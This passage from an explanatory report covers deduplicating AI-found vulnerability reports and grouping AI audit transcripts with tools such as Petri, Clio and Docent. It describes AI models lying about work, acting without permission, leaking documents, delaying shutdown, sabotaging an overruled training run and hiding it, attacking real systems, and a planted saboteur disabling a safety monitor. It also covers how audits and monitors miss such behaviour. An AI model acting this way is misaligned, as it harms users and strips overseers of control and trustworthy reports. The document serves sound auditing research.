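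The bad reports then almost disappeared, but the volume didn't fall. According to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), by April Stenberg was receiving more and more very good reports, nearly all written with the help of AI. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send guesses, but the models also improved in the same months, so it is hard to say which change did more to improve the reports. In June, curl announced a month-long suspension of its channels for vulnerability reports.

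Obvious junk is quick to close, as Ellis points out, but a plausible report takes a skilled person an hour to rule out. Stenberg finds the new reports polished and technically correct but often wrong about security. They describe a real bug and call it a vulnerability, much as models overrate severity elsewhere, and the maintainer has to work out whether it is one. Stenberg also observes that new findings tend to be less serious. His slides list 27 projects besides curl under the heading "The drowning", including the Linux kernel, Python, git and Wireshark.

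Open-source projects face similar pressure from code submissions. In a Linux Foundation survey, 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that, on average, about one in four submissions to their projects was low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' greatest concern. These figures are impressions, and the question grouped AI-written code with bad code, so they don't show how much of it was unusable. At curl, by contrast, Stenberg has seen the flood only in vulnerability reports, not in ordinary issues or code submissions.

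### The same bug from several finders

Every grouping method described so far works on the findings of one team. If five teams run the same model on the same library, the maintainer may receive five reports of one bug, even if each team groups its own crashes perfectly and reports each bug once. The teams can't prevent this by comparing findings in public, because they keep a finding secret until there is a fix or the disclosure window closes.

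The number of duplicates depends on how much the teams' findings overlap. Take an invented library with 100 bugs and five teams, each of which finds 50 bugs on average, so that the maintainer receives about 250 reports. If each team finds a given bug with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

```
1 - (1 - p)^5
```

In one case, every bug is equally hard to find, with p = 0.5. In the other, all the teams use a model that finds half the bugs easily (p = 0.9) and the other half rarely (p = 0.1).

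| Case | Reports | Different bugs found | Duplicate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs equally hard | 250 | 97 | 153 |
| Same easy bugs for every team | 250 | 70 | 180 |

With the shared model, the maintainer reads as much but finds more duplicates and learns about fewer bugs. Stenberg attributes the duplicates at curl to people running the same tools.

Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding's details before it publishes the details, so that anyone can later check that they haven't changed. These hashes can't help another team recognise a duplicate, because two descriptions of the same bug have different hashes even if the wording differs only slightly. A hash of something simpler, such as the name of the faulty function, would match more often. But an attacker could then hash every function name in the project and see which functions contain unfixed bugs.

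The maintainer sees all the reports, so it falls to them to work out which ones describe the same bug. The quickest way is to fix one bug and then rerun the crashing inputs from the other reports, but that works only for reports that include an input. Until then, the maintainer has to read the reports and compare their causes, and a large pile of unread reports may contain the same bug many times.

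Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that vulnerability reports no longer warrant special treatment, because everyone can run the same models. Valsorda formerly led the security team of the Go programming language, where he taught new members that a vulnerability report deserves a prompt answer, an investigation and credit for the reporter, unlike an ordinary issue, which a maintainer may ignore. Reporters earned this treatment by giving maintainers an insight that was hard to come by and keeping it secret until a fix was ready. Language models have made such insights easy to get, and attackers can get them from their own models before anyone publishes them. The scarce resource is now the work of deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help with that because the maintainer has no reason to trust the stranger's judgement.

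Valsorda's argument works best against reports copied from a model without checking. It is weaker for a report with a crashing input, since the maintainer can run the input without trusting anyone. It also assumes that maintainers can run an equally good model. He concedes in a footnote that "anyone" is an exaggeration, though he expects open models to catch up within one to three months. Maintainers who scan their own code still have to check the results, but they then have one list with one grouping, and can look up each outside report there instead of investigating it from scratch.

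Ellis, who helped to build the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, defends the older principle that a queue should never exclude a real vulnerability. He argues that a false alarm wastes an hour, but rejecting a real report means missing the bug and perhaps making the researcher less willing to report the next one. This is still true of a bug that only one person has found. If five teams are likely to find it, ignoring one team's report does less harm, although the maintainer can't tell in advance which kind of bug a report contains.

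### Reducing the load

One remedy is for finders to do more checking before they send reports. Suppose a finder reduces 2,000 raw findings from six projects to 99 checked reports, or about 16 per project. At three hours each, near the low end of Stenberg's range, a maintainer would still need more than a working week to review 16 reports, compared with about six months for the 330 or so raw findings per project. Such a large cut could also remove real bugs, and only a check of the discarded findings would show how many.

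A finder can also send a fix with each report. Stenberg says that reports to curl rarely contain one, though the tools can write patches and tests. Including fixes would save curl's maintainers only a modest amount of time, because fixes are quick and confirming the bug takes most of the time. A patch still helps the maintainer confirm the bug, because it shows exactly which code the reporter blames, and the maintainer can apply it and see whether the crash stops. The wrong patches from PatchIsland showed that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug, so someone has to read the patch too. Some kernel maintainers also ignore the fixes that Handa writes for bugs syzbot found, because they don't consider the bugs worth looking into.

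A third approach is to send fewer reports. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to disclose more slowly so they have time to design patches, and Anthropic considers how many reports a project already has when it contacts the maintainers. Other programmes limit what they accept, for example by allowing each researcher one open report at a time or by restricting AI-assisted submissions. Ellis accepts such limits as a way to gain time but calls them the wrong long-term answer, because a vulnerability remains even if nobody is allowed to report it.

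Slower disclosure leaves a confirmed bug in the released software for longer, and another team, or an attacker with a similar model, may find it there. The delay does the least harm when the finder reports serious bugs at once and holds back only minor ones, which requires judging severity correctly. While holding reports, the finder can also group them by cause and send a maintainer one report for several crashes that need the same fix.

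## Summarising and grouping audit transcripts

A developer who audits a language model also collects many repeated findings, but has no crashing input to rerun and no patch to test them with. The developer can group the findings using only the transcripts and what the judge wrote about them.

### From seed instruction to scores

One of Petri's built-in seed instructions, `manic_episode_sycophancy`, is a single paragraph. According to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from the nonprofit Meridian Labs, which now develops the tool, the auditing agent builds the whole session from that paragraph, and the judge scores the session for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and several dozen other kinds of behaviour.

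The demonstration of Petri's first release produced 1,554 transcripts if each of its 111 seeds ran once on each of the 14 models. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two different auditing agents, which gave 362 transcripts per target model. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript, so each target received 1,086 sets of scores.

The judge's output has changed since the first release, whose format appears in Safety Research's *Scorer*. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* describes the current one.

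| | First release | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of behaviour scored from 1 to 10 | 36 | 38 |
| What the judge reads | The conversation as the target saw it | Every branch, including those the agent abandoned |
| Reasons | A justification for the scores | A justification for each score above 1 |
| Evidence | Quoted passages | Numbered messages that each claim refers to |
| Checks on the audit itself | Failed set-up, repetitive loops, target's awareness of the test | The same, plus the realism of the scenario |

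Each time the agent rolls the conversation back, it starts a new branch. An agent may try several times before the target misbehaves, so someone who read only the final branch wouldn't know about earlier refusals and would miss anything alarming in the abandoned branches. The message numbers let a reader check a doubtful score against the exact turn.

Meridian Labs advises looking at the checks on the audit before any other score. If the agent never set up a coherent scenario, the target's scores are meaningless. Removing such sessions first serves the same purpose as dropping library frames from a stack trace before hashing it.

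Petri 2.0 also uses a second model to check each of the auditing agent's messages and return implausible ones for rewriting, and Anthropic rewrote the older seeds to be more realistic. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models noticed the test by a median of 47.3%. They also made some planted temptations harder to notice by placing them later and among ordinary material. Several models took fewer unrequested actions, and Anthropic found from reading the transcripts that some had missed the opportunity. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaved well or that the session did not test it.

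Averaging hides rare behaviour too. When a team runs a seed several times, Petri by default reports the mean score for the seed. Four runs that score 1 and one that scores 9 average 2.6, which looks harmless in a sorted list. The effect is much stronger across a whole audit. Anthropic converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1 for its charts, and one transcript with the highest possible score from all three judges adds less than 0.003 to the average over 362 transcripts. A developer who compares only averages would overlook that transcript, much as someone who counts crashes would overlook bug G in cxxfilt.

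### Why a transcript has no stack trace

A stack trace is useful because programs crash in different functions. But a language model runs the same sequence of calculations for every word it writes, so a trace of the software that runs the model would look the same whether the answer was honest or a lie.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the closest thing in a transcript to a record of why the model acted as it did. But the target model writes that text itself, and it may not match what the model then does. Petri's judge scores this mismatch as a separate kind of behaviour. The reasoning may also be missing. In the Petri 2.0 tests, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models without reasoning by default, hoping to see more varied behaviour.

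Tool calls look more promising, since each has a name and arguments like an entry in a program's log, but a hash of them would separate two sessions in which the target did the same thing. The auditing agent invents new tools for each session, so one session might have a tool called `send_email` and another, from the same seed, `outbound_mail`. A hash of raw memory addresses similarly separates two runs of the same input.

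Transcripts also differ from crashes because an audit continues after the first bad act, while a sanitizer report covers a single error. A target may lie in turn 6 and leak a document in turn 20, so its transcript belongs in two groups, which hashing and most clustering methods don't allow. One solution is to split the transcript into separate findings, each with its own passage, before grouping.

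### Four possible signatures

A tool could still replace the stack hash with the seed, the judge's highest score, the passage the judge quotes, or a short summary of the behaviour. The ten invented transcripts below show how each substitute fails. The target tends to claim work it hasn't done (A), act without permission (B), report its employer to outsiders (C) and lie to avoid being shut down (D).

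| No. | Seed | What the target did | Passage quoted | Highest score | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair a program | Never ran the tests | "All 14 tests pass." | Deception | A |
| 2 | Repair a program | Never ran the tests | "The suite is green now." | Deception | A |
| 3 | Repair a program | Deleted the user's old files | "I cleared out the old folders." | Initiative | B |
| 4 | Book a trip | Never contacted the hotel | "Your room is confirmed." | Deception | A |
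| 5 | Book a trip | Paid before the user had chosen | "I went ahead and paid." | Initiative | B |
| 6 | Summarise company files | Wrote to a regulator | "I have notified the agency." | Whistleblowing | C |
| 7 | Summarise company files | Sent memos to a newspaper | "The reporter has the memos." | Leaking | C |
| 8 | Summarise company files | Opened 2 of 40 files | "I have read every file." | Deception | A |
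| 9 | Hand over to a new system | Copied no notes | "The notes have finished copying." | Deception | A |
| 10 | Hand over to a new system | Delayed its shutdown after copying the notes | "The notes have not finished copying." | Deception | D |

The next table shows the groups that each signature produces. It includes two kinds of summary, one that mentions the task and one that describes only the conduct.

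| Signature | Groups | Tendencies it splits | Tendencies it mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4 | A into 4, B into 2 | A with B, C and D |
| Highest score | 4 | C into 2 | A with D |
| Exact quoted passage | 10 | A into 5, B into 2, C into 2 | None |
| Summary with the task | 7 | A into 4, B into 2 | A with D |
| Summary of conduct only | 3 | None | A with D |

Grouping transcripts by seed requires no extra computation, but the seed describes what the auditing agent was trying to provoke, and the target may do something else. Here it produces four groups, which matches the number of tendencies, but each group contains a mixture of them.

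Grouping by highest score also gives four groups, the correct number, and works much better, but the groups are still not the right ones. It splits C because Petri has separate scores for whistleblowing and leaking, and both fit a target that sends its employer's documents to outsiders. It also puts transcript 10, the rarest and perhaps the most serious, with five ordinary false claims about work. The judge would presumably score 10 high for self-preservation too, but the rule keeps only the top score. Grouping by the full set of scores of 5 or more would separate it, but with 38 scores the groups quickly become too specific. Two transcripts of the same tendency would land in different groups whenever a minor score was 4 in one and 5 in the other. Hashing more frames of a stack trace has the same drawback.

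The table leaves out Petri's most general scores, such as the one for anything "concerning". These scores would be high in nearly all ten transcripts and would put those transcripts in one group, so a tool has to ignore them, just as crash deduplication tools ignore the stack frames `abort` and `raise`.

A real pattern from Petri 2.0 would cause the same problem. Anthropic found that Grok 4 repeatedly took an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. Grouping transcripts by their highest score would put some of these under initiative and others under deception, depending on which the judge scored higher, even though the pattern was worth reporting because the two occurred together.

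Quoted passages are almost never identical, so exact matching merges almost nothing. Comparing their embeddings would probably merge 1 and 2, but it could also merge 9 and 10, whose passages differ by one word. The important difference between 9 and 10 is whether the notes had actually been copied, which can only be determined from other parts of the transcript.

A summary can include this information, which makes it the best of the four, but its quality depends on the instructions given to the summarising model. If the summary mentions tests, hotels and files, tendency A is split by topic. If it describes only the conduct, A stays in one group, but transcripts 9 and 10 are both summarised as "made a false statement about its work". Asking for the target's apparent aim as well would separate 10, but it would also encourage the summarising model to guess at motives, and different guesses about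 transcripts 1 and 4 would split A again.

Whichever signature is used, a large group may only mean that somebody wrote many seeds on that theme, much as a fuzzer can find one easy bug 31,103 times. Anthropic calls the number of seeds that could bring out each behaviour "largely arbitrary".

### Clio: embedding short descriptions

The best-documented system for grouping conversations by summary is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

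1. Extract "facets" from each conversation. Some are simple counts, such as the number of turns. For others, a model answers a question, such as what task the user asked the assistant to perform.
2. Compute an embedding of one of the written answers and divide the embeddings into clusters with k-means.
3. Have a model read samples from each cluster and write a title and a description.
4. Arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, again with k-means and a model, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.
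5. Display the clusters on a map that an analyst can search, colour and zoom.

The meaning of the clusters depends on the facet, the question asked about each transcript. The usual question is what the user's task was, but in an audit the seed sets the task, so clustering on the answers would mostly reproduce the team's own list of seeds. The team has to ask how the target behaved instead.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, which a model had generated from a list of broad categories, each divided into narrower ones. Clio clustered the conversations and placed the clusters under the broad categories. It put 94% of conversations in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The result held across languages.

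That is a strong result for broad topics, but it doesn't show how well Clio separates narrow behaviours. A conversation counts as correct if its cluster falls in the right broad category, even if Clio has split one narrow topic across ten clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. Topics are also easier to recognise than behaviour. A conversation about traffic planning uses traffic vocabulary throughout, while a false claim about a test may take up one line in a session about something else.

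Clio has found patterns that no single conversation would reveal. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed that one operation was running the accounts, which Anthropic then banned. Several such operations varied their wording enough to escape a search for repeated text.

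Clusters can also expose errors in a scoring system. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged the conversations with how concerning a model rated them. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the researchers found mistakes, including filters that flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and missed translations of sexually explicit text. An audit team could compare two judges in the same way.

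Tamkin and colleagues write that the system isn't useful for finding rare patterns, such as one example of extreme misuse, but these are what audits most need to find. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an odd one joins the nearest cluster. With three clusters for the ten invented transcripts, number 10 would almost certainly be grouped with the false claims about work. A density-based method like GPTrace's could have left it on its own.

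Clio also discards small clusters in ordinary use, because a description of a few people's conversations might identify those people. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations. In joint research with outside partners, Anthropic shares only descriptions of the clusters and the number of conversations in each. Audits involve no real users, so neither restriction is necessary, and a reviewer can open any transcript, even one that forms a cluster by itself.

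Cost is not an obstacle to summarising and grouping transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, although audit transcripts would cost more because they are usually much longer than chats.

### Docent: asking a question first

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, starts with a question instead of clustering everything. In its older workflow, described in Transluce's *Search and Clustering*, the user writes a rubric, which can be as short as "cases of cheating" or as long as a full definition. A language model reads each transcript, marks whether it matches, and explains why, citing the relevant passages. Docent then clusters the explanations of the matches.

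Transluce now recommends a more flexible version, which Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. The user describes the aim to a coding agent, which writes a short program. One example works like this:

1. A database query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A model reads each one separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and if so which and why.
3. A second query collects the answers into one list.
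4. A single call to the model reads the whole list and groups the failures by root cause.

A model can then reread the transcripts and assign each one to a group, with the group names as the only permitted answers. This step is worth the extra computation because, without it, a transcript's group depends on a single description that the model wrote before any groups existed.

Docent's model compares the answers directly, so the user can ask it to group by cause, which an embedding can't do on request. On the invented set, the question "Did the target give a false account of its work, and why?" would return transcripts 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 and 10 with a reason for each. The reason for number 10 is different, so it has a fair chance of getting its own group. The search would miss the four transcripts about unauthorised acts and reports to outsiders, because the question only covers false accounts.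 Clio includes every conversation, even if it groups the rare ones badly. A careful team would use both, clustering broadly to suggest questions and then searching to answer them.

Groups can be divided further. Transluce's *Docent Agent* includes an instruction to cluster GPT-5.1's failures repeatedly until each category is specific enough for the developer to take a clear next step. This practical stopping rule resembles the definition of a bug as whatever one minimal fix repairs, but it is looser because nobody has to take the step and check whether the failures stop.

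Transluce's *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* reports that it took about 15 minutes with Docent to find agents cheating on SWE-rebench, a test that asks models to make real changes to software. Transluce also used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks, by comparing a failed and a successful run of the same task. These cases show that Docent can find real problems quickly. They don't measure how often it splits one problem into several groups or merges two problems into one, which would take a labelled set like the one Herter and colleagues used for crashes.

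Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs, also applies a fixed set of questions to large numbers of transcripts. The institute uses the answers partly to find out whether a failure comes from a limit in the model's ability or only from a bug or a refusal.

### Summaries of summaries

A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. One agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so no model can read a thousand transcripts together. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic handled this in 2024, when it first let Claude operate a computer and wanted to watch for misuse.

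A model first reduces each session to a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the world and details such as the language. Several hundred summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt. The model uses them to write a report on the overall pattern, rate the possible harm on a set of tiers and cite representative sessions that a person can open.

The second level can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single session. For example, hundreds of requests from one user to click a button could be a scheme to defraud advertisers, even though any one of them could be an ordinary website test. The model also has instructions to flag anything plainly harmful that isn't on its list, which is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

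Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared first-level summaries with the original sessions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Summaries with minor gaps passed, so a passing summary could still omit a detail that seemed unimportant. Even at 98%, an audit of 2,300 sessions would have about 46 summaries with a serious gap, and nothing in the summary shows where the gap is.

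Sumers and colleagues found the second level harder to measure because it contains broader inferences. Reviewers read each report and, if it suggested a violation, opened the sessions it cited and a random sample of others. They concluded that the reports were highly reliable. But reviewers opened sessions mainly when a report looked suspicious, so this method was much better at detecting false alarms than harms the reports had left out.

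In transcript 10, an invented example, the target writes a sentence near the end of a long session, just before an administrator is due to switch the target off. A summary could omit that one sentence.

| Level | Text | What is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "The notes have not finished copying." | Nothing |
| Summary of the session | The target moved its notes to a new system and sent one inaccurate progress message. | That the message delayed the shutdown |
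| Summary of 300 sessions | Handovers succeeded, though progress messages were sometimes inaccurate. | Which session, how often, and that the error helped the target |

Neither summary is false. The first model had perhaps 300 tokens for the whole session, and nothing prompted it to connect the message with the shutdown. A 1,500-token final report on 300 sessions has five tokens per session, so most sessions can appear only as part of a general statement. A reader of the last row would have no reason to look further.

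Citations help only if every level of summarising preserves them. Transluce warns that each step in Docent can cite only what the user passes directly into it, so a final report written from summaries can cite the summaries but not the messages behind them. It is therefore worth passing the judge's quoted passages and message numbers up with each summary. They take up space, but copying passages word for word avoids the changes in meaning that paraphrasing can introduce.

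Raising the limit on what a model can read at once helps with the second level but doesn't restore the sentence if the summary left it out. A more direct remedy is to ask the first model a specific question alongside the general one, such as whether the target said anything untrue shortly before a shutdown, though this only works for behaviours somebody has thought of.

### How a summary differs from a crash report

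GPTrace also groups texts by their embeddings, but its texts come from a fixed program, AddressSanitizer, which prints the same kinds of information for every crash. A developer can therefore learn what the reports always leave out and where else to look.

A summarising model selects details separately for each transcript, so two summaries of the same transcript may differ, and two transcripts showing the same behaviour may get summaries that emphasise different things. The embeddings then reflect the summariser's choices as well as the target's behaviour. If GPTrace puts a crash in the wrong group, the original report is short enough to read and compare. When a transcript is 200,000 tokens long, people often read only the summary.

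Language models also tend to state claims more broadly than their sources do. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch reports on an analysis by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) of nearly 5,000 model-written summaries of scientific work. Many models broadened the original claims even when instructed to be accurate, and newer models seemed especially prone to this. A summary of an audit transcript can easily make the same error, changing "said once that the tests had passed, without running them" to "misreports test results". The second wording would fit many more transcripts, and it presents a single event as a habit, when the audit is supposed to determine whether the habit exists.

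The target also wrote half of the text being summarised. A sanitizer doesn't rely on a program's account of its own behaviour, but a summarising model reads the target's explanation of its conduct and may adopt it. If the target in transcript 7 had written that company policy required it to inform the press, the summary might describe a routine disclosure. Sumers and colleagues kept the summariser's exact instructions secret because of the risk of deliberate attacks. In an audit, a fluent justification may be enough to mislead the summariser even if the target isn't attacking it.

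Summarising each transcript with two models from different developers would at least show where the choice of summariser matters. If one summary mentions a lie and the other doesn't, a person should read the transcript.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by AI agents that had left over a thousand extremely long transcripts. Because of the volume, its researchers had to rely heavily on what they call "often-unreliable AI agents" for the analysis, and they list this reliance among the investigation's limitations.

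### What system cards report

Developers publish their audit results mainly in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards group audit results by the behaviour the judge scored. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, scored on roughly 30 dimensions, for a total of about 69,000 scores for one model.

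The card for Claude Opus 4.8 groups such scores into families: harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusals to cooperate, misleading users, other concerning acts on the model's own initiative, character, and behaviour that affects how far to trust the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also groups results by family. Above the families is a single figure for overall misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on this measure.

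Groups based on scores stay the same from one model to the next, so a developer can see whether a new model lies more than the old one. Clusters that a model creates separately for each audit don't allow that comparison. But grouping by score leads to the error shown in the invented set, where different faults share a score and one fault appears under several scores.

More specific scores reduce this error. Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had a model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. One was claiming to have finished a task that wasn't done, which Anthropic scored separately from lying to the user. With these two scores, transcripts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 could form one group and transcript 10 another. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight behaviours and about the same on dodging sensitive political or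 social questions. A single deception score could have hidden that exception.

Some cards also use Petri to compare Claude with other developers' models. According to *Petri*, another page of the notes on Mythos Preview, three models from different companies scored each transcript and Anthropic averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's bias but hides disagreement. Scores of 1, 1 and 10 average 4, the same as three scores of 4, though only the first set suggests that one judge noticed something the others missed.

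When it released Petri, Anthropic called turning behaviour into numbers "inherently reductive" and found the tool most valuable when researchers also read transcripts carefully. It says the Sonnet 5.5 scores are most useful for comparing models, because the judge scores every behaviour in every session, including sessions where it is unlikely to come up. Very different models can also have the same average score. A model that tells serious lies in 41 of 4,100 sessions, scoring 10 in those and 1 in the rest, has a mean lying score of 1.09. A model that is slightly evasive in 369 sessions, scoring 2 in those and 1 in the rest, has the same mean.

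## Testing transcript groups and choosing what people read

Researchers have no patch to test whether audit transcripts belong together, so they rerun the scenario, change part of it, or change the model, and see whether the behaviour persists.

### Substitutes for a patch

Rerunning a scenario shows whether a behaviour was a one-off. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each scenario 20 times on each model. In one scenario, the model acts as a research agent at an AI company, where the project lead has overruled its objections to a training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one transcript, it replaced the data the training depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone normally. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and it did so in one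 run.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model misbehaves. For 11 cases in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 could still misbehave in up to 16% of runs. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by these rates. Reruns also don't reveal the cause. A target that lies in half the runs of two scenarios may have a different reason in each.

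Changing one feature of the scenario gets closer to the cause of the behaviour. When Anthropic varied the whistleblowing scenarios described earlier, removing the target's freedom to act on its own usually had the largest effect. For example, GPT-5's average score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. If the same small change stops the behaviour in two scenarios, they probably belong in one group.

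Researchers can also edit a recorded session instead of building a new scenario. Anthropic did this after Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The exercises should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it available. Anthropic's researchers restarted each session just before a harmful step, changed one detail, and counted how often the model continued.

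In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The table shows how often it still accessed the company's systems after each edit, including when it only read data.

| Edit to the transcript | Model accessed the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
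| A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large one. That fits the model's answers, which usually described the company as real and the attack as authorised.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last message, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The incident evidently happened partly because the model tends to continue what it is already doing, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

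An edit can also be too broad to identify a cause. A note that forbids contact with all other systems would stop many kinds of misconduct, much as PatchIsland's error-catching wrapper would stop many unrelated crashes. A researcher learns more from the banner because it changes less. Another weakness, which Anthropic points out, is that edited replays keep the earlier part of the session, so the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving.

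Changing the model is the nearest equivalent of fixing a bug. In the work on automated researchers mentioned earlier, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, one at a time. On deception, the best method closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and in Petri audits, which suggests they had changed the model's behaviour and not just its answers to particular questions.

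Retraining can change much more in a model than the behaviour it targets, so two groups of transcripts that both disappear afterwards may have had different causes. Rerunning scenarios that retraining should not affect, such as ordinary requests the model used to fulfil, would help show whether the model has only become more cautious in general.

Steering is quicker. It strengthens or weakens a concept without retraining, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that inhibits the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If the model stops behaving well under such a test, it had probably behaved well because it recognised the audit.

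However, steering can produce false evidence of the misconduct it is meant to uncover. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had no tendency towards. AI agents that investigated with this tool identified the real problem in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat with the model.

### Models with planted behaviours

Calculating those percentages requires knowing the right answer. For crashes, researchers get it from old bugs whose fixes are public. For audits, they train a fault into a model and check whether the audit finds it.

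Anthropic's 2025 study of auditing agents tested three kinds of agent this way:

- An investigator looked for one hidden goal in a model that would not reveal it. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings. Single agents tended to get stuck on their first idea.
- An evaluation builder received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
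- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with the target without knowing what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The last result comes closest to an ordinary audit, and it depends on the human reader. The investigator's result is probably somewhat inflated, since Anthropic used the same hidden-goal model to develop and test the agent.

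*AuditBench* later provided a larger test set of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

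An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest version, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

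One set of tools let the agent read summaries of the 50 Petri transcripts with the highest scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour. Agents with these summaries did slightly worse than agents without them, 30.9% against 35.5%. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. In 41 of 64 attempts, agents with the summaries recognised a model that gives in to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 without. But they recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without.

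There seem to be two reasons. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so many planted behaviours rarely came up. The agents also relied too much on what they read. They questioned the target about a third as often as other agents, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. In one case the summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy. Human reviewers who begin with the transcripts the judge ranks highest could make the same mistakes.

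#### An audit with an innocent control

Every model in *AuditBench* has something for an agent to find, so the agent never has to decide that a model is harmless. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They mixed three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic with two that they had not. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed.

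Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, knew only that some of the five models might be saboteurs. He had two hours and the output of about 2,100 audit sessions, based on about 700 seed instructions. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

The automated part of the audit identified only one saboteur. The other two scored no higher on average than the harmless models, and the final report did not identify them as saboteurs. Yet the scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. The system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other minor misconduct. Bowman found most of the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts, and the score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

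This supports reading individual transcripts, but the saboteurs were easier to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The harmless models, however, made the task harder, because their special training had left them worse behaved than the released Claude models.

#### Are planted faults easier to find?

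Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, and researchers can sometimes identify the behaviour directly from that change. A fault that arises by accident during ordinary training may be spread more widely and appear less consistently. *AuditBench* acknowledges this, and Anthropic's study also warns that planted behaviours may not be representative.

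Some evidence points the other way. Models with real faults usually haven't been trained not to confess them. An agent also fails the test if it reports one of the base model's own oddities instead of the planted fault. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, so the method isn't limited to artificial faults.

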